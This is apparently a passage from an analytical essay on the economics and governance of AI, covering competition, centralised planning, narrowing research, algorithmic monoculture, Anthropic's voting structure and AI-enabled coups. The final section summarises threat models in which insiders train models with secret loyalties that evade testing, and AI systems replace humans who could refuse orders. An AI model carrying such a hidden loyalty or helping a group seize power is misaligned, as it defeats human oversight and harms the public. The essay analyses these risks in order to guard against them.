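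Japan is a more interesting case than the Soviet Union because its firms competed and did very well for a time. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones. About two thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes, which closely linked groups of companies did well. Frey thinks the same arrangements held Japan back once the most important innovation moved to software. In the United States, meanwhile, antitrust policy had opened markets to newcomers by putting pressure on IBM and breaking up AT&T.

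Later results have weakened Frey's evidence from AI. He noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning, while leaner methods had passed 20 percent. Since then, the largest developers have built models that solve famous open problems in mathematics. They did this by changing how they trained their models as well as by making them larger, and several companies were competing to do it. Frey's argument is therefore stronger against combining all frontier research in one national project than against an industry with five or ten rivals.

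### Could AI solve the planner's problem?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI could remove the obstacle to central planning that Hayek identified. Hayek argued that people can't pass on much of what they know, and that no planner could process it all anyway. AI might relax both limits by learning skills from recordings of experts at work and by analysing far more information than a manager can.

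Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort by *λ*, but only at the *K* sites that headquarters can keep track of. A manager working alone can achieve a fraction *α* of what the same effort would be worth in partnership with headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

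If ten cafés have an *α* of 0.2 and headquarters can keep track of only two of them, coordination must make effort more than 6.2 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, a multiple of 1.25 is enough.

This assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. When it can't, in the model it is better for the managers to own their cafés, because they then have more reason to learn what their neighbours like to eat. The same reasoning may help explain why so many British tweakers worked for themselves. A millwright knew gears by feel, and an employer could not obtain that knowledge without the millwright. A company that could train an AI on the millwright's work would depend much less on the millwright.

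Retail chains began to centralise decisions long before language models. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

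Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI may still handle rare situations badly, that people may want human judges and doctors, and that the law may require them. They also concede that local decisions may work better in periods of innovation or uncertainty. Frey is writing about those conditions, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a headquarters that can predict every shop's biscuit sales doesn't necessarily know what to invent next.

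The model also does not specify the goals of headquarters. It compares forms of ownership by the total value they produce, regardless of who receives it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry that large firms would have more money for lobbying, and that the companies whose AI summarises the news would influence what voters know. People might also invest less in education if AI made their knowledge less valuable.

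### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues studied AI papers from before the chatbot boom and found that the range of topics had stopped widening. They also found that research involving companies covered a narrower range than academic research but had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, and did less work on other methods, on health and on the social effects of AI.

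More recent studies also find narrowing. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and measured how much the vocabulary differed between pairs of papers. The average difference fell almost steadily throughout the period in computer science but hardly changed in mathematics and physics. The decline started well before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to researchers concentrating on subjects such as deep learning and generative AI.

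The change is more abrupt at leading AI conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted fewer than 340 papers a year on language models at five conferences up to 2022, and 3,720 in 2025. The share of all papers that were on language models rose from less than 4 percent to 19 percent. But papers on other topics also nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to 16,100, so their smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that most of these topics lost researchers.

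Neither study tests whether companies caused the narrowing. Academics may have moved to language models because the models worked. Only about 10 percent of papers at ten leading conferences between 2018 and 2022 acknowledged company funding, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. Those papers cited other company-funded work only about 2 percent more than expected.

Companies influence much of what AI researchers build and where they work. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Academics who want to study the most capable models have to study what a few companies have chosen to make.

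A field should put more effort into a method that works, but the history of deep learning is a good argument for also pursuing some alternatives. Researchers had many of its main ideas by the 1980s, though these became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, partly thanks to graphics chips that other companies had developed for video games. If every funder in 1990 had backed only the most successful method of the day, few people might have been left to try neural networks on the new chips.

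Safety research also has gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion.

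The universities did little better, at 6 percent, so moving research out of companies might not fill the gap by itself. Strauss and colleagues think a shortage of data is part of the problem. Companies can see how people use their models and where the models fail, but outside researchers mostly can't. In Cornwall, by contrast, anyone who read *Lean's Engine Reporter* could see how engines were performing at working mines.

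### When many products share one flaw

When thousands of products are built on a few models, a flaw in one model can affect every product that uses it. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each system has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the systems are independent, about ten hospitals have a failure each year, and the others can help them. If all the hospitals use the same model and the failure comes from a flaw in that model, most years pass without a failure, but about once a century all 1,000 hospitals have one at the same time. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but sharing a model could be far more dangerous.

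Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that when institutions share a model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier evidence that even different systems tend to fail the same people when they are built from the same pretrained parts.

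Hiring is a common example. If ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in ten.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and warn against judging algorithms by analogy with crops. Raghavan's view carries some weight because he helped formalise the worry about monoculture in 2021. One weakness of the hiring example is that ten human recruiters are not independent either. They read the same CV and may share prejudices, so the true figure without AI is much higher than one in ten billion.

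Monoculture is similarly difficult to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the result depends on how researchers would expect independent models to behave. Suppose two models each get 5 percent of easy questions and 45 percent of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard. Each is wrong 25 percent of the time, so a researcher who ignored difficulty would expect both to be wrong on about 6 percent of questions. Even if the models had nothing in common, both would be wrong on about 10 percent, because both make more errors on hard questions.

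A shared model also makes flaws easier to fix. A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct a mistake for every customer in one day, whereas news of a dangerous boiler design had to reach each owner separately. Open-weight models lose some of this advantage, because their developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic?

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 shows unusually clearly who controls a frontier developer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that two shares carry most of the power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one, which has 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other and uses it to elect a majority of the board.

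At the time of the filing, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. One trustee ran a health charity, one ran a foreign-policy institute, one had chaired the Federal Reserve, and one taught physics at Harvard. Anthropic describes the trust as independent and says its members have no financial stake in the company. The trust had already appointed a majority of the board's directors.

Eleven people therefore held most of the formal power over a company whose shares the public could buy. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If a majority of the founders can't agree, however, the votes attached to their share are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

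A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that it stops shareholders who want quick profits from pushing the company to release a model early or drop research that doesn't pay. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which Lichtenberg notes they can do without losing control. But the structure protects the founders' and trustees' judgement whether it is good or bad, and the public can't replace either group.

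Formal votes also give an incomplete picture of who chooses the research. Directors rarely pick experiments, and customers and researchers can leave. The founders and trustees matter most in unusual decisions, such as whether to delay a model or dismiss a chief executive. The owner of a British workshop could make such decisions for only one business.

### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

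A more extreme worry is that whoever controls advanced AI could use it to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought. People who seize power have always needed help from others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove this protection.

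The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. If it needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only ten people and a large number of obedient AI systems, the chance is about 90 percent. Real people influence one another, so the first figure is too low, but the difference would still be large.

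Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could help a small group stage a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone inside a developer could train a model with a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, and later models might inherit it. A few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities useful for this, such as planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. No one has carried out such a coup, and the danger depends on AI becoming much better at military and political work.

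More developers would help with some of this. A company can't as easily keep an ability to itself when competitors are only months behind, and a secret loyalty in one company's model wouldn't affect a competitor's model unless the competitor built its model from that one. But more developers would do little to stop a president who already commands an army and orders AI systems for it. Power can also become concentrated without a coup, for instance if a few owners receive most of the income from AI and voters come to depend on their systems for information.

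The obvious remedy is to give many more people access to powerful AI, but the main objection is that this would also spread dangerous abilities. As an invented example, if five organisations each have a 0.1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe with a model, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 0.5 percent. If 10,000 people have access and each has a tenth of that 0.1 percent chance, the figure is about 63 percent. Even very trustworthy users can therefore be dangerous in large numbers when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that can build working cyberattacks, is a mild example of the problem.

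For most uses of AI, this objection is weak. A better translation program harms nobody if a million people have it, and wide access lets people develop uses that the large companies would not have thought of. But the same general model may be able to translate a letter, design a pump and attack a hospital's computers, so a developer that publishes the model's weights releases all these abilities together.

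Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful abilities among several independent institutions, setting clear rules for their use, and auditing for secret loyalties. A legislature or court, for example, could have its own access to a frontier model and use it to check what the government was doing with AI. This would spread power more widely without giving everyone the model, but developers would still decide what to build next unless those institutions also had some say in the research.
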